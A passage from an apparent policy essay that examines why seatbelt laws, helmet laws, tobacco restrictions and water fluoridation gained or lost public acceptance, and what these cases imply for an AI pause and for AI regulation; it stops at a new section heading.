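In a crash, the car stops but the people inside keep moving until they hit something. A belt holds them back from the steering wheel and windshield and keeps them from being thrown out. It cuts the risk of death for someone in the front seat of a car by about 45 percent.

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the benefit might disappear because drivers who feel protected drive less carefully, an effect called risk compensation. If he was right, seatbelt laws could leave total deaths unchanged while shifting some of them from drivers to pedestrians and cyclists, who never agreed to take on that risk. The laws would then fail the effectiveness condition, and Mill would object to them.

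If the theory is right that belted drivers are more reckless, deaths should rise among people outside the car, whom belts don't directly protect. Some early studies found such a rise, including Harvey and Durbin's (1986) study of the British law. But a study of one country before and after one law can't easily separate the law's effects from those of other changes at the time.

Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), had better data, because American states passed their laws in different years. They collected figures on belt use and deaths from 1983 to 1997 in all fifty states and the District of Columbia. In a simple comparison, places with more belt use had more deaths among people in cars, because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous. To correct for this, the two economists compared each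 state with itself over time, allowed for national trends, and counted only the changes in belt use that the new laws had produced. They found that belts clearly reduced deaths inside cars and had no significant effect on deaths outside them.

The benefit was smaller than officials claimed. Cohen and Einav estimate that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, or 4 to 8 percent of traffic deaths. The federal government expected 5,536, or about 14 percent. Its figure is roughly what results from assuming that belts cut each new wearer's risk by 45 percent and that new wearers are as likely to crash as everyone else. The second assumption is probably wrong, because cautious people tend to obey a seatbelt law first, and those who hold out are disproportionately drunk drivers and speeders.

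The result has held up fairly well. Anderson, Liang and Sabia reproduced it in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (2022) and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for being unbelted cut deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 percent. Weaker laws, which allow a ticket only after a stop for something else, had smaller effects that depended on the statistical method. Most of their tests showed no risk compensation, but a few did, including several that gave populous states more weight. Far fewer people die outside cars than inside them, so a modest increase in those deaths would be hard to detect. The safest reading is that some drivers may take a little more risk, but belts still save many more lives than are lost as a result.

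### The helmet laws that states repealed

Good evidence is not enough to make people accept a law, as the history of American motorcycle helmet laws shows. Congress passed a Highway Safety Act in 1966 that threatened states with the loss of federal highway money unless they adopted approved safety programs, and from 1967 those programs had to include a helmet law for all riders. By 1975, 47 states had one. In 1976, as the Secretary of Transportation prepared to penalize the last three, Congress took away his power to require helmet laws. Twenty-nine states then repealed their laws or limited them to young riders.

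Many of the people who opposed helmet laws did not object to helmets. Cycle World's *Helmet Politics* (1980) said that everyone on the magazine's staff wore a helmet on every ride, but it opposed making them compulsory. NHTSA had tried a version of the social-cost argument, that a motorist who injured a rider without a helmet could owe more in damages, but this did not persuade the magazine.

Repeals of motorcycle helmet laws provided an unplanned test of their effect. *Motorcycle Helmet Laws Save Lives and Reduce Costs to Society* (1991), a review by GAO, the investigative office of Congress, covered 46 studies, 20 of which compared death rates with and without a law for all riders. Rates were mostly 20 to 40 percent lower while such a law was in force. Helmet use was between 92 and 100 percent under these laws and generally between 42 and 59 percent otherwise. In the studies that followed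 a state through both enactment and repeal, death rates fell after enactment and rose by a similar amount after repeal. This is stronger evidence than a single before-and-after comparison, because a general improvement in roads or medicine would not have reversed when a law was repealed.

Motorcycle helmet laws remained politically contested. Some states brought their laws back, but a new round of repeals began in 1997 with Arkansas and Texas. NHTSA found that within about a year, helmet use fell from 97 percent to 52 percent in Arkansas and 66 percent in Texas. Louisiana had repealed its law, restored it in 1982, and repealed it again in 1999. Rider deaths there then doubled, according to NHTSA, although part of the increase may reflect a rise in registered motorcycles. Congress tried financial pressure a second time and again withdrew it, according to the Congressional Research Service's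 *Motorcycle Safety*. *Paternalism and its discontents* (Jones and Bayer, 2007) attributes the repeals to organized riders, who kept winning them despite overwhelming evidence that the laws saved lives.

### What probably caused acceptance

These five measures make a rough test of the usual explanations for why people accept a safety law.

| Measure | What it asked of people | How it was adopted | What happened |
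|---|---|---|---|
| British helmet law | A helmet on every ride | Parliament, with little debate in 1962 | Still in force |
| British seatbelt law | A few seconds per trip | Parliament, after eight years of debate | Still in force |
| American interlock | A few seconds per trip, with no way to refuse | A federal agency, after little testing | Congress cancelled it after 14 months |
| American seatbelt laws | A few seconds per trip | State legislatures, after industry lobbying | Four states repealed theirs and later passed new ones |
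| American helmet laws | A helmet on every ride | State legislatures, under federal pressure | Most states repealed or narrowed them |

Seatbelt laws probably gained acceptance partly because buckling up takes little effort. Drivers hardly notice it once it becomes a habit, whereas a motorcyclist who enjoys the wind notices a helmet all day. It also helped that cars already had belts, so neither drivers nor governments had to buy anything new when the laws took effect. But people hated the ignition interlock, which kept a car from starting until the belts were fastened, even though it had both advantages. They must have minded losing control as well as spending a few seconds buckling up.

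The fall in deaths came after the laws, so it can't explain why legislatures passed them, though it may have helped keep them in place. Seatbelt laws had an advantage in this respect because most voters ride in cars and could imagine themselves among the survivors, even though a belt makes little difference to any one person's odds in a given year (Rose's prevention paradox). But evidence that a law saves lives does more to justify the law than to make it popular, and some legislatures repealed motorcycle helmet laws even though the benefit had been measured accurately.

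Long debate seems to have accompanied acceptance rather than caused it. Britain debated seatbelts for eight years and barely debated helmets in 1962, yet both laws lasted. It may matter more that people see a law as their own legislature's decision. The two measures that failed most badly were an agency's rule and a set of state helmet laws passed under federal threats to withhold money. But these are only two cases, and the helmet laws' failure could also reflect how unusually well organized motorcyclists were. The social-cost argument is also a doubtful cause of acceptance, because Americans heard it about helmets and still repealed those laws.

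The most likely reason people came to accept seatbelt laws is that wearing a belt became a habit. In the American states with figures from before and after the law, average belt use rose from 31 percent to 48 percent immediately after it passed. In New York, it rose from 16 to 52 percent. In Britain, fewer than half of drivers wore belts before the law, and about nine in ten people in front seats wore them once it took effect. People rarely keep campaigning against something they do several times a day without thinking. Seatbelts are now so uncontroversial that *Vaccination, Risks, and Freedom* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2019) could use them as the easy case in an argument about vaccines.

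Belt use doesn't measure support for the law, since some people buckle up only to avoid a ticket. But support also grew, sometimes even where no law was in force. Massachusetts voters repealed their seatbelt law in a 1986 referendum, went without one for seven years, and then upheld a new one in 1994. By then nearly every other state had a law, and people could see that the warnings about tyranny had mostly not come true.

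Most people in Britain supported a seatbelt law before it passed, though most drivers weren't yet wearing belts. Much of the American support came only after the laws did. This is awkward for the view that a government needs people's agreement before it restricts them, because a strict requirement for prior consent would have delayed laws that most Americans now accept and that saved thousands of lives in the meantime.

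The later acceptance of seatbelt laws doesn't show that governments can impose a measure and count on approval afterward. Approval ten years later doesn't mean the public consented when the law passed. Officials can only predict that approval will come, and they have been wrong before. NHTSA expected the seatbelt interlock to get drivers into the habit of buckling up, but drivers disconnected it. Expecting the public to come to accept an AI pause is a similar prediction, and a pause would give most people no new behavior to repeat until it became a habit.

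## How did tobacco control move from warnings to bans?

Researchers had strong evidence in 1950 that cigarettes cause lung cancer, but British shops can legally sell them to any eighteen-year-old until January 2027. For most of the time in between, governments let people decide whether to smoke and argued over how strongly to warn them. The move to a ban took more than four times as long as the equivalent step for seatbelts, which Britain required people to wear 18 years after requiring them in new cars.

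| Year | Step | Years since 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | British and American studies link smoking to lung cancer | 0 |
| 1964 | The US Surgeon General names smoking as a cause | 14 |
| 1966 | American packs carry a warning | 16 |
| 1971 | Cigarette advertising leaves American television and radio | 21 |
| 1998 | Manufacturers settle with the American states | 48 |
| 2002–2007 | New York, Ireland and England end smoking in bars | 52–57 |
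| 2005 | The WHO's tobacco treaty takes effect | 55 |
| 2025 | The Maldives bans tobacco by year of birth | 75 |
| 2027 | The United Kingdom's ban by year of birth begins | 77 |

### Evidence without a mechanism

The first good evidence came from case-control studies, which compare the habits of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published one from London hospitals in 1950. They found 2 nonsmokers among 649 men with lung cancer and 27 among 649 men of similar ages with other diseases. The odds of being a smoker were therefore about 14 times as high in the cancer group, though this estimate is rough because that group included only two nonsmokers. Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham reported a similar pattern in the United States the same year.

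Patients who blame cigarettes for their illness may exaggerate how much they smoked. To avoid this problem, Doll and Hill wrote to British doctors in 1951, asked about their smoking, and then tracked deaths among the roughly 40,000 who replied. By 1956 the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per thousand among men who didn't smoke and 1.66 per thousand among the heaviest smokers, about 24 times as high. Lighter smokers had rates in between.

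The statistician R. A. Fisher, a pipe smoker who advised the industry, suggested that a gene might make people both crave tobacco and develop cancer. In 1959 the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and several colleagues worked out how common such a gene would have to be. Suppose smoking is harmless, the gene multiplies the risk of cancer by *r*, and a share *p* of smokers and a smaller share *q* of nonsmokers carry it. The smokers' risk divided by the nonsmokers' risk is then

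(1 + *p*(*r* − 1)) / (1 + *q*(*r* − 1)),

which stays below *p*/*q* however large *r* is. To explain a ninefold difference in risk, the gene would have to be more than nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. Nobody knew of one that was. A mere doubling of risk would have been much easier to explain away.

The Surgeon General's advisers concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men, and that the average male smoker had nine to ten times a nonsmoker's risk. They did not know how smoke turns a healthy cell cancerous. Researchers had produced tumors by painting tar on mice, but it took until 1996 for a team to show that a chemical in smoke damages a tumor-suppressing gene at the points where lung tumors often carry mutations.

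The government could act without this knowledge because its question was a different one. It needed to know whether fewer people would die if fewer people smoked, and those who had quit were already dying of lung cancer less often than those who carried on. (Hill set out his well-known tests for judging such evidence in 1965.)

### Selling doubt

American cigarette manufacturers responded to the scientists' findings in January 1954, ten years before the Surgeon General did. They bought advertisements in more than 400 newspapers, promising to pay for research and to treat people's health as "paramount to every other consideration in our business". The committee they set up hired scientists and kept calling for more studies. Third Bit's blog essay *Taming Tobacco* explains that the companies needed only enough uncertainty to make politicians hesitate and let smokers hope, so they didn't have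 to disprove the findings.

Internal papers that came out through leaks and lawsuits show that tobacco companies deliberately created doubt about the harms of smoking. "Doubt is our product," an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969. The company's top lawyer had written in 1963 that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In 1994, the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The companies' own research had confirmed that smoking was harmful, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested as a guide to regulating AI.

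Manufacturers also promised to regulate their own marketing. In 1964, while federal regulators were drafting a blunt health warning, the companies adopted a code that banned advertising aimed at people under 21. But by the end of the 1980s, R.J. Reynolds was advertising Camel cigarettes with a cartoon camel.

Congress replaced the regulators' draft warning with a milder one, that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Bommasani and colleagues report that tobacco companies had lobbied for the milder wording and fought stronger proposals, including a South Dakota bill to put a skull and crossbones on every pack. The federal law also overrode stricter state efforts. Bommasani and colleagues think tougher warnings would have changed smoking habits more, which is plausible, though nobody can measure the effect of a label that was never used. The weak label later helped manufacturers in court,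 because they could argue that any smoker who sued had known the risk.

In 1994, Mississippi sued tobacco companies for the money it had spent treating sick smokers, so smokers' decision to smoke no longer decided the case. By 1998, 46 states had settled with the four largest manufacturers for $206 billion over 25 years. The companies also agreed to limit marketing to minors and to disband the organizations they had used to spread doubt about the harms of smoking. Slow Boring's *The forgotten politics of "big tobacco"* points out that a legislature might not have been able to impose those marketing limits, because the First Amendment gives advertising some protection, but companies can give up almost any right in a settlement.

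### Other people's smoke

Until the 1970s, the main argument for restricting smoking was the smoker's own health. In 1981, the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that nonsmoking women married to heavy smokers died of lung cancer about twice as often as those married to nonsmokers. Later research estimated that living with a smoker raises a nonsmoker's risk of lung cancer by 20 to 30 percent.

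That is far weaker than the association Doll and Hill found, and Cornfield's argument does little to rule out other explanations for such a small difference. Yet this weaker evidence did more to get smoking out of bars and offices than the stronger evidence had. A waitress in a smoky bar has not accepted the risk in the way her customers have, so the harm principle applies to her, and legislators no longer had to defend overruling smokers for their own good. They were willing to act on a smaller risk and less certain evidence because the risk fell on people other than the smokers.

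New York banned smoking in nearly all its bars and restaurants in 2002. According to the newsletter Slow Boring, the ban seemed radical at the time but provoked little electoral backlash, and most states soon copied it. The newsletter attributes this to the fact that most people don't smoke and don't like the smell. If so, the medical evidence helped justify the bans, but people accepted them largely for non-medical reasons.

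*Slow Boring* also says that bystanders accounted for relatively few of the lives saved by New York's campaign against smoking. Most of the benefit presumably went to smokers who quit or cut down as smoking became more of a nuisance. So although officials defended the law as protection for bystanders, much of its effect was paternalistic. Any official who intended that effect but cited only the protection of waitresses failed the test of public justification.

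New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, later tried to limit the size of sugary drinks. He couldn't argue that the drinks harmed bystanders, and the courts struck the rule down on the ground that his health board had exceeded its powers. But a health law can survive without a claim of harm to others. The same board had banned trans fats from restaurants in 2006, and that ban lasted, probably because diners couldn't taste the difference.

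The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, a treaty that took effect in 2005, helped such measures spread. It commits governments to taxes, smoke-free places and advertising limits, and to keeping the industry's interests out of health policy. Third Bit credits it with giving political cover to health ministers who needed it. After Australia passed a law in 2011 requiring drab packs without logos, Philip Morris challenged it under an investment treaty between Australia and Hong Kong. The arbitrators dismissed the case in 2015 because the company had rearranged its ownership to route the Australian business through Hong Kong.

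### Addiction and children

Advocates also found a better argument for protecting smokers from themselves. In 1988 the Surgeon General compared nicotine's addictiveness to that of heroin and cocaine. That made restrictions on smoking look like soft paternalism, especially when the smokers were children. When President Bill Clinton moved to regulate tobacco in 1996, he promised to put Joe Camel and the Marlboro Man "out of our children's reach forever". The courts ruled that his Food and Drug Administration lacked the power to regulate tobacco. Congress granted it that power in 2009, with a Senate vote of 79 to 17.

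The same argument applies to taxes. Economists generally find that a 10 percent rise in price cuts cigarette consumption in rich countries by about 4 percent, and that teenagers respond more than adults. But adults who don't intend to quit also pay the tax.

*Challenges in legitimizing further measures against smoking* (Lund and Saebo, 2024) examines how many such adults there are. Campaigners often claim that about 70 percent of smokers want to quit, a figure Lund and Saebo think comes from crude survey questions. They built an index from four answers: how much smokers wanted to quit, whether they expected to be smoking in future, whether they had a plan to stop, and whether they had tried before. On this index, 48 percent of Norwegian smokers had little or no interest in quitting, and 33 percent had a strong interest. Only about 15 percent met the researchers' definition of addiction, which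 requires smoking daily, recognizing the harm and continuing despite a strong wish to stop.

Norway banned tobacco advertising in 1975 and now requires plain packaging. Its remaining smokers mostly know the risks, and their taxes probably cover the costs they impose on others. Lund and Saebo ask what entitles officials to put more pressure on these people, especially since many are poor and have no influential advocates. They would prefer the government to steer smokers toward less dangerous nicotine products, such as snus and e-cigarettes.

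Their definition of addiction leaves out a heavy smoker who has failed to quit so often that he no longer wants to try. British campaigners cite another figure, that three-quarters of smokers wish they had never started. Both findings can be true, because a man of fifty may regret the cigarette he accepted at fifteen and still not want to quit now. His regret is a much stronger reason to stop teenagers from starting than to make it harder for him to keep smoking.

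### Bans by year of birth

A ban by year of birth follows this reasoning. It lets existing smokers carry on but stops shops from ever selling to anyone born after a certain date. Lund and Saebo class it as hard paternalism. That description is only partly true at first, when the ban affects eighteen-year-olds, but it fits better each year as they get older. In 2049, the British law will prevent a forty-year-old from buying cigarettes that a forty-one-year-old can buy.

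New Zealand passed the first national generational tobacco ban in 2022, covering everyone born from 2009 onward. A new coalition government repealed it in February 2024, before the age rule had stopped any sales to adults. The Asthma and Respiratory Foundation NZ complains in *Health* (2026) that daily smoking has since stuck at 6.8 percent. The loss of the age rule can't be the cause, because the oldest people it covered were fifteen at the repeal. But the law would also have lowered the nicotine in cigarettes and closed most tobacco outlets, and those measures could have reduced smoking by now. The Labour Party campaigned in the 2026 election on restoring the policy, according to Health Coalition Aotearoa's *Election 2026* (2026).

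The Maldives was the first country to enforce such a ban, from November 1, 2025. It goes further than New Zealand's did because it restricts smokers directly as well as shops. People born from 2007 onward may not buy or use tobacco, TRT World's *Maldives enforces world’s first generational tobacco ban* reports. State media presented the ban as part of the president's vision of a "competent, morally upright, and diligent citizenry", according to Sakshi Post's *Maldives enforces generational tobacco ban, outlaws e-cigarettes nationwide*. Mill had ruled out coercing people for their own moral good, as well as for their physical good.

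The birth-year rule still stands, but in July 2026 parliament halved the import duty on cigarettes, which the government had more than doubled in late 2024. The cut should bring the price of a pack down from about 250 rufiyaa ($16) to 125. *A WHO rate, unseen studies and a U-turn* (Hameed, 2026) reports that legal imports fell by 77.5 percent in 2025 and that a parliamentary committee found that smuggled cigarettes now outnumbered legal ones. Smokers began turning to smuggled brands after the tax increase, a year before the birth-year ban, so the episode is better evidence about sudden price rises than about bans by age. One opposition member blamed the haste, complaining that the government had settled a national health measure "over a single afternoon".

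In October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then the United Kingdom's Conservative prime minister, proposed a ban on tobacco sales based on date of birth, and his Labour successors carried it through (Rigley, *Last generation of smokers*). It became law on April 29, 2026. From January 1, 2027, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after January 1, 2009, and adults may not buy it for them (NHS, *What is the new law on tobacco*, 2024, updated 2026). Smoking itself remains legal for everyone.

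The UK Government's *Tobacco and Vapes Bill becomes law* (2026) defended the law with the arguments that had worked before, about children, addiction and second-hand smoke. Officials predict that the law will prevent 154,800 deaths in England by 2100. The estimate comes from a model, since no country has yet had such a ban for long enough to test the prediction.

About 68 percent of the British public support the policy, according to a YouGov survey for the charity Action on Smoking and Health (ASH), but Nigel Farage, the leader of Reform UK, says he would repeal it. Both facts come from LabourList's *Labour will be the Government that finally ended smoking* (2026), an article by a campaigner for the law who doubts that Farage would go through with it. New Zealand's experience suggests that his threat is serious. A new ban is easier to repeal because few people know they benefit from it and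 nobody has had time to get used to it.

In an essay in Parry and colleagues' collection, John Coggon, a professor of law at Bristol, writes that British governments have long defended each tobacco measure as a nudge, a mild push that leaves people free to smoke, while openly planning for the measures together to end smoking. He calls this long-game regulation. Judging each step separately means that nobody ever has to justify the goal of ending smoking. Many people who accept a gradual phase-out would say an overnight ban would have been wrong, and Coggon asks them why a government may eradicate smoking over thirty years if it may not ban it tomorrow.

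Coggon sees two consistent answers. One is to oppose gradual changes as well as sudden ones. The other, which he leans toward, is to admit that governments may sometimes override liberty for the sake of health, and argue about speed on practical grounds. Sudden changes can do unexpected damage, so going slowly is often wise.

His argument helps supporters of an AI pause by implying that abruptness alone doesn't make a restriction unjust. But it also means that they can't cite the public's tolerance of tobacco control as consent to a halt. Smokers got used to small restrictions one at a time over sixty years, whereas a pause would require AI developers to stop on the first day.

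### What writers on AI take from tobacco

Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco to argue for disclosure, and they take no position on any particular bill. Cigarette companies knew more about their product than the public did, and the public was harmed as a result. AI developers also know the most about their own models, so Bommasani and colleagues want them to publish their risk assessments. They also want independent experts to check the developers' claims, because tobacco companies misled people even about published findings. The researchers add that openness might have spared the tobacco companies decades of lawsuits.

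The lesson about disclosure may apply even more strongly to AI. Doll and Hill could study smokers without any cigarette company's permission, and by 1954 anyone could read the results. Outside researchers can test a chatbot that is on sale, but they can't examine an unreleased model without the developer's permission. A 2024 index gave major developers an average score of 31 percent for openness about how they reduce risks and 15 percent for openness about their models' effects on society.

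None of this is a case for a pause. Disclosure is comparable to the warnings of 1966, and a sales ban came much later, after governments had tried nearly everything else. The California team also lists differences between tobacco and AI. A country can regulate its own cigarette market despite some smuggling, while software crosses borders easily. Nobody can opt out of widespread AI's effects on society, which is also a difference under Dworkin's test.

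*Why comparing social media and tobacco misses the point* (2026), by the anti-smoking charity ASH, responds to Denmark's prime minister, who had said she would rather her children smoked than let them loose on social media. ASH objects to ranking the two harms, because cigarettes kill nearly two-thirds of long-term users and a ranking doesn't help a government decide what to do. But it finds the comparison useful for showing how governments respond when evidence of harm threatens a rich industry, and it concludes that waiting for companies to regulate themselves rarely works.

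The same distinction applies to AI. Tobacco's death toll isn't evidence of how dangerous AI is, but the tobacco industry's broken promises of 1954 and 1964 are a fair reason to distrust voluntary commitments from AI companies. But ASH has spent decades fighting an unusually dishonest industry and may expect the worst of others. Bommasani and colleagues say they don't assume AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives.

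### Companies that admit the danger

Tobacco companies denied that their product was harmful, whereas the leading AI companies say publicly that theirs is dangerous and continue to build it. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI asked for legal limits.

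The contrast holds for tobacco only until about 1999, when Philip Morris acknowledged on its website the medical consensus that smoking causes lung cancer but kept selling cigarettes. It also supported the 2009 law that put tobacco under federal regulation, while rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect its market lead. Cigarette makers now speak of a smoke-free future, which a LabourList contributor calls "smoke and mirrors PR". The tobacco industry, too, now admits the danger but keeps selling cigarettes, and smoking still kills about 60,000 people a year in England, according to ASH's *New year, new smokefree future*.

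An AI executive's warning is also a different kind of evidence from a tobacco company's secret memo. The memos recorded what company scientists had learned about a harm that was already killing people, and executives hid them because they were damaging. AI executives are predicting a harm that hasn't happened. Their warnings deserve some weight because they invite regulation. But warning that a product could threaten humanity also tells investors that it is powerful, and the largest companies can best afford a licensing system, so outsiders still have to ask what the prediction is based on.

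AI companies argue that if careful developers stop, careless ones will take the lead, which sounds like a better reason to continue than any the cigarette makers had. The closest tobacco parallel was the "light" cigarette, which companies marketed as a healthier choice for people who were going to smoke anyway. Light cigarettes were no safer, and American regulators eventually banned the term as misleading. An AI company's claim to be careful may be better founded, but outsiders need to check it too.

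Cigarette makers could argue that anyone who smoked after reading the warning on a pack had accepted the risk. AI companies can't argue this about people who never use their products, so if the companies' warnings are right, they strengthen the case for restricting those products under the harm principle.

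## Why is water fluoridation still disputed after eighty years?

People who object to fluoride in their tap water have to find other water, which is harder than refusing to buy cigarettes or leaving off a seatbelt. In 1945, Grand Rapids, Michigan, became the first city to add fluoride to its water supply, and about 400 million people in 25 countries now drink fluoridated water (Patel, Patrick and Dyer, 2025, *The ethics of community water fluoridation*). Fluoridation costs very little, requires no action from the public and has had official backing for most of its history, but two American states banned it in 2025.

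### How it works and what it costs

Bacteria on the teeth turn sugar into acid, which dissolves minerals out of the enamel. Fluoride helps the minerals return. According to the American Dental Association's *Fluoridation FAQs*, fluoride that a child swallows also strengthens the enamel before the teeth come through. But by 2001 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had concluded that fluoride works mainly on the surface of teeth already in the mouth. That weakens the case for fluoridating water, because toothpaste puts fluoride on the same surface.

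The research that led to water fluoridation began early in the twentieth century, when dentists in Colorado noticed that people with mottled brown teeth had unusually little decay. Chemists later traced the stains to natural fluoride in the water. Surveys in the 1930s and 1940s suggested that about 1 milligram per liter gave children most of the protection with little of the mottling, which dentists call fluorosis. American water systems now aim for 0.7 milligrams per liter.

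The economists Ran and Chattopadhyay (2016) reviewed American fluoridation schemes and put the yearly cost at 11 cents to $4.92 per person in communities of at least 1,000 people. Small towns pay the most per person because fewer residents share the cost of the equipment.

### No orders and no exit

Unlike a seatbelt law, fluoridation doesn't require people to change what they do, so some supporters conclude that it isn't coercive at all.

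People who object to fluoride have few ways to avoid it. Boiling the water concentrates the fluoride, and an ordinary carbon filter jug removes little. A reverse-osmosis filter under the sink removes most of it, but it can cost hundreds of dollars and doesn't treat the water at school or in a café. Wealthier families can avoid fluoridation most easily, and they also need it least.

In this respect fluoridation is more like the ignition interlock, which Congress cancelled after 14 months, than like a seatbelt law. Drivers rebelled against the interlock because they couldn't ignore a car that wouldn't start, but fluoridated water tastes like any other water, so most people who drink it never think about it. This probably helps explain why fluoridation has lasted, but it also means that public tolerance can be weak. People who wore seatbelts learned from habit that they were harmless, while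 people who drink fluoridated water have no comparable experience, and some first hear about it from a neighbor who wants it stopped.

An opponent who loses a vote on fluoridation still gets fluoride every time she turns on the tap. If she could avoid it for a few dollars, she might stop objecting. People in Switzerland can choose, because shops there sell fluoridated salt next to plain salt. Basel, the one Swiss city that fluoridated its water, stopped in 2003, when it could rely on salt instead.

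### Consent, medicine and poorer children

*The ethics of community water fluoridation* (Patel and Dyer, 2025), the second article in the same series, reviews 51 texts from 15 countries and classes 15 as supporting fluoridation, seven as opposing it and 29 as neutral. These counts are approximate because many writers only implied their position. Patel and Dyer's main criticism is that most of the texts borrowed principles meant for a doctor treating one patient. Those principles tend to put the patient's own choice first, so a measure that nobody can individually accept or refuse fails almost automatically.

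Some opponents say that fluoridation breaches the Nuremberg Code, the rules on consent that American judges set out in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors. The code governs experiments on human beings, so it applies poorly to a long-established water service. A simpler complaint, that people never agreed to fluoride and can't refuse it, is much harder to dismiss. Even *Water fluoridation today*, a 2026 review by supporters, calls the concern valid, while arguing that the benefits outweigh it.

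Jiang and colleagues, writing about New Zealand in 2014, replied (in Patel and Dyer's summary) that if a town needs individual consent to start fluoridating, it also needs consent to stop. This is a good reply to anyone who demands unanimous consent, because no shared water supply could meet that standard. But families who don't want fluoride are in a worse position, because they need an expensive filter, while families who lose fluoridated water can buy fluoride toothpaste for a few dollars.

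Opponents also call fluoridation mass medication. Fluoride in water is a medicine if a medicine is any substance given to prevent disease, an assumption in two of the opposing texts. Supporters answer that fluoride occurs naturally in some water at similar levels, but this is a weak argument because arsenic also occurs naturally in water. The British medicines regulator treats fluoride in water as part of the diet and outside its remit. This position settles which agency is responsible but leaves open whether a waterworks should add fluoride.

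Waterworks also add chlorine without asking anyone's permission, but hardly anyone calls that medication. Chlorine kills germs that spread from person to person, so the harm principle supports it. Fluoride helps prevent tooth decay, which mostly hurts the person who has it, so fluoridation is hard paternalism toward an adult who knows about fluoride and doesn't want it.

Children differ from adults because they don't choose their diet and can't make their parents buy toothpaste or take them to a dentist. Patel, Patrick and Dyer argue that freedom can include being free *to do* things, so good teeth may give people more of it. A child kept awake all night by an abscess has lost some freedom too. And because fluoridation requires no effort from parents, it should help most in homes where nobody supervises the brushing. This is the strongest moral argument for fluoridation, and it depends on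 whether poorer children actually gain more.

In *Water Fluoridation* (2014), Peckham and Awofeso described the evidence on that point as weak and generally of poor quality. They oppose fluoridation, but researchers who do not oppose it have since reached a similar view.

The principle of least infringement raises a further difficulty, since toothpaste and supervised brushing at school deliver fluoride and let people refuse. Whether they work as well as fluoridated water depends on who gets them. Song and Kim (2021), in *Community Water Fluoridation*, point out that dental data cannot settle the philosophical part of the dispute. That is true of consent, but the arguments about poorer children and milder alternatives both depend on data.

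### The benefit shrank

In an early study, researchers compared Grand Rapids with nearby Muskegon, which had little fluoride in its water. After 11 years, decay among Grand Rapids children born since fluoridation began had fallen by more than 60 percent. By then Muskegon could no longer serve as a comparison, because its officials had seen the first results and started fluoridating in 1951. Researchers had not assigned the towns at random, so other differences between them might have contributed, but several pairs of towns showed large reductions.

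Fluoride toothpaste became common in the following decades, so Cochrane, an organization that pools the results of medical studies, separates studies done after 1975 from earlier ones. Its latest review is *Water fluoridation for the prevention of dental caries* (Iheozor-Ejiofor, Walsh and colleagues, 2024). "Caries" means tooth decay. The table compares the review's results for newer studies with those of the 2015 edition, which relied mostly on studies from 1975 or before.

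| Effect of starting fluoridation | 2015 edition, mostly older studies | 2024 edition, studies after 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Decayed, missing or filled baby teeth | 1.8 fewer per child | 0.24 fewer per child |
| Children with no decay in their baby teeth | 15 percentage points more | 4 percentage points more |
| Children with no decay in their permanent teeth | 14 percentage points more | 3 percentage points more |

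The newer estimate for baby teeth comes from only two studies, covering 2,908 children. Its margin of error runs from a very slight disadvantage to a benefit of about half a tooth, and the reviewers have low confidence in it. Cochrane Oral Health's *Updated review* includes 21 studies of starting fluoridation and only one of stopping it. The studies measured decay only in children, so the review can't show what fluoridated water does for adults.

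A much larger English study found similar results when it compared the dental records of 6.4 million adults and adolescents from 2010 to 2020. Those in fluoridated areas needed slightly fewer invasive treatments, and the study found no significant effect on inequalities, according to Dental Nursing's *water fluoridation is less effective than in the past study reveals*. Cochrane found too little evidence to tell whether fluoridation affects inequalities.

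A quarter of a tooth per child is about 240 teeth in a town with a thousand children. The English study estimated that fluoridation cost £10.30 per person over the decade and reduced the health service's spending on each dental patient by £22.26. So fluoridation may still pay for itself, at least where the equipment is already running. The case is weaker for towns that would have to build a plant, and the Cochrane review advises such towns to think carefully about cost, acceptability and monitoring first.

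*Benefits of water fluoridation in decline, review finds* reports that the reviewers attribute the decline to toothpaste. If they are right, fluoridation became less necessary as a less intrusive alternative spread, while the objection that people have not consented to it remained as strong as it was in 1945. A measure that was proportionate when it prevented nearly two bad teeth per child may not be when it prevents a quarter of one. A smaller benefit also justifies less risk, such as the possible effect on children's intelligence that Chinese researchers began to report in the late 1980s.

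### What the toxicologists concluded about IQ

The National Toxicology Program (NTP), a federal body that assesses whether substances are harmful, started reviewing research on fluoride and the brain in 2016. It published its conclusions in August 2024, after outside scientists had criticized earlier drafts. The *NTP monograph on the state of the science concerning fluoride exposure* (2024) finds "with moderate confidence" that higher fluoride exposures, such as from drinking water with more than 1.5 milligrams per liter, are consistently associated with lower IQ in children. "Moderate" is the second highest of the program's four confidence levels.

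The National Toxicology Program's *Fluoride Exposure* found too little data to tell whether fluoride at 0.7 milligrams per liter, the level recommended for American water supplies, affects children's IQ. An association between fluoride and lower IQ also doesn't prove that fluoride was the cause. The main studies came from countries including China, India, Iran and Mexico, where some children took in far more fluoride than they would from fluoridated American water. The review covered fluoride from all sources, found no evidence that it harms adults' thinking and did not assess its benefits to teeth.

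"Insufficient data" doesn't show that 0.7 milligrams per liter is safe or that it is harmful. The finding applies more directly to places where the water naturally contains a lot of fluoride. About 1.9 million Americans get water with at least 1.5 milligrams per liter from natural sources, which is legal because the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allows up to 4.0.

### From uncertainty to a court order

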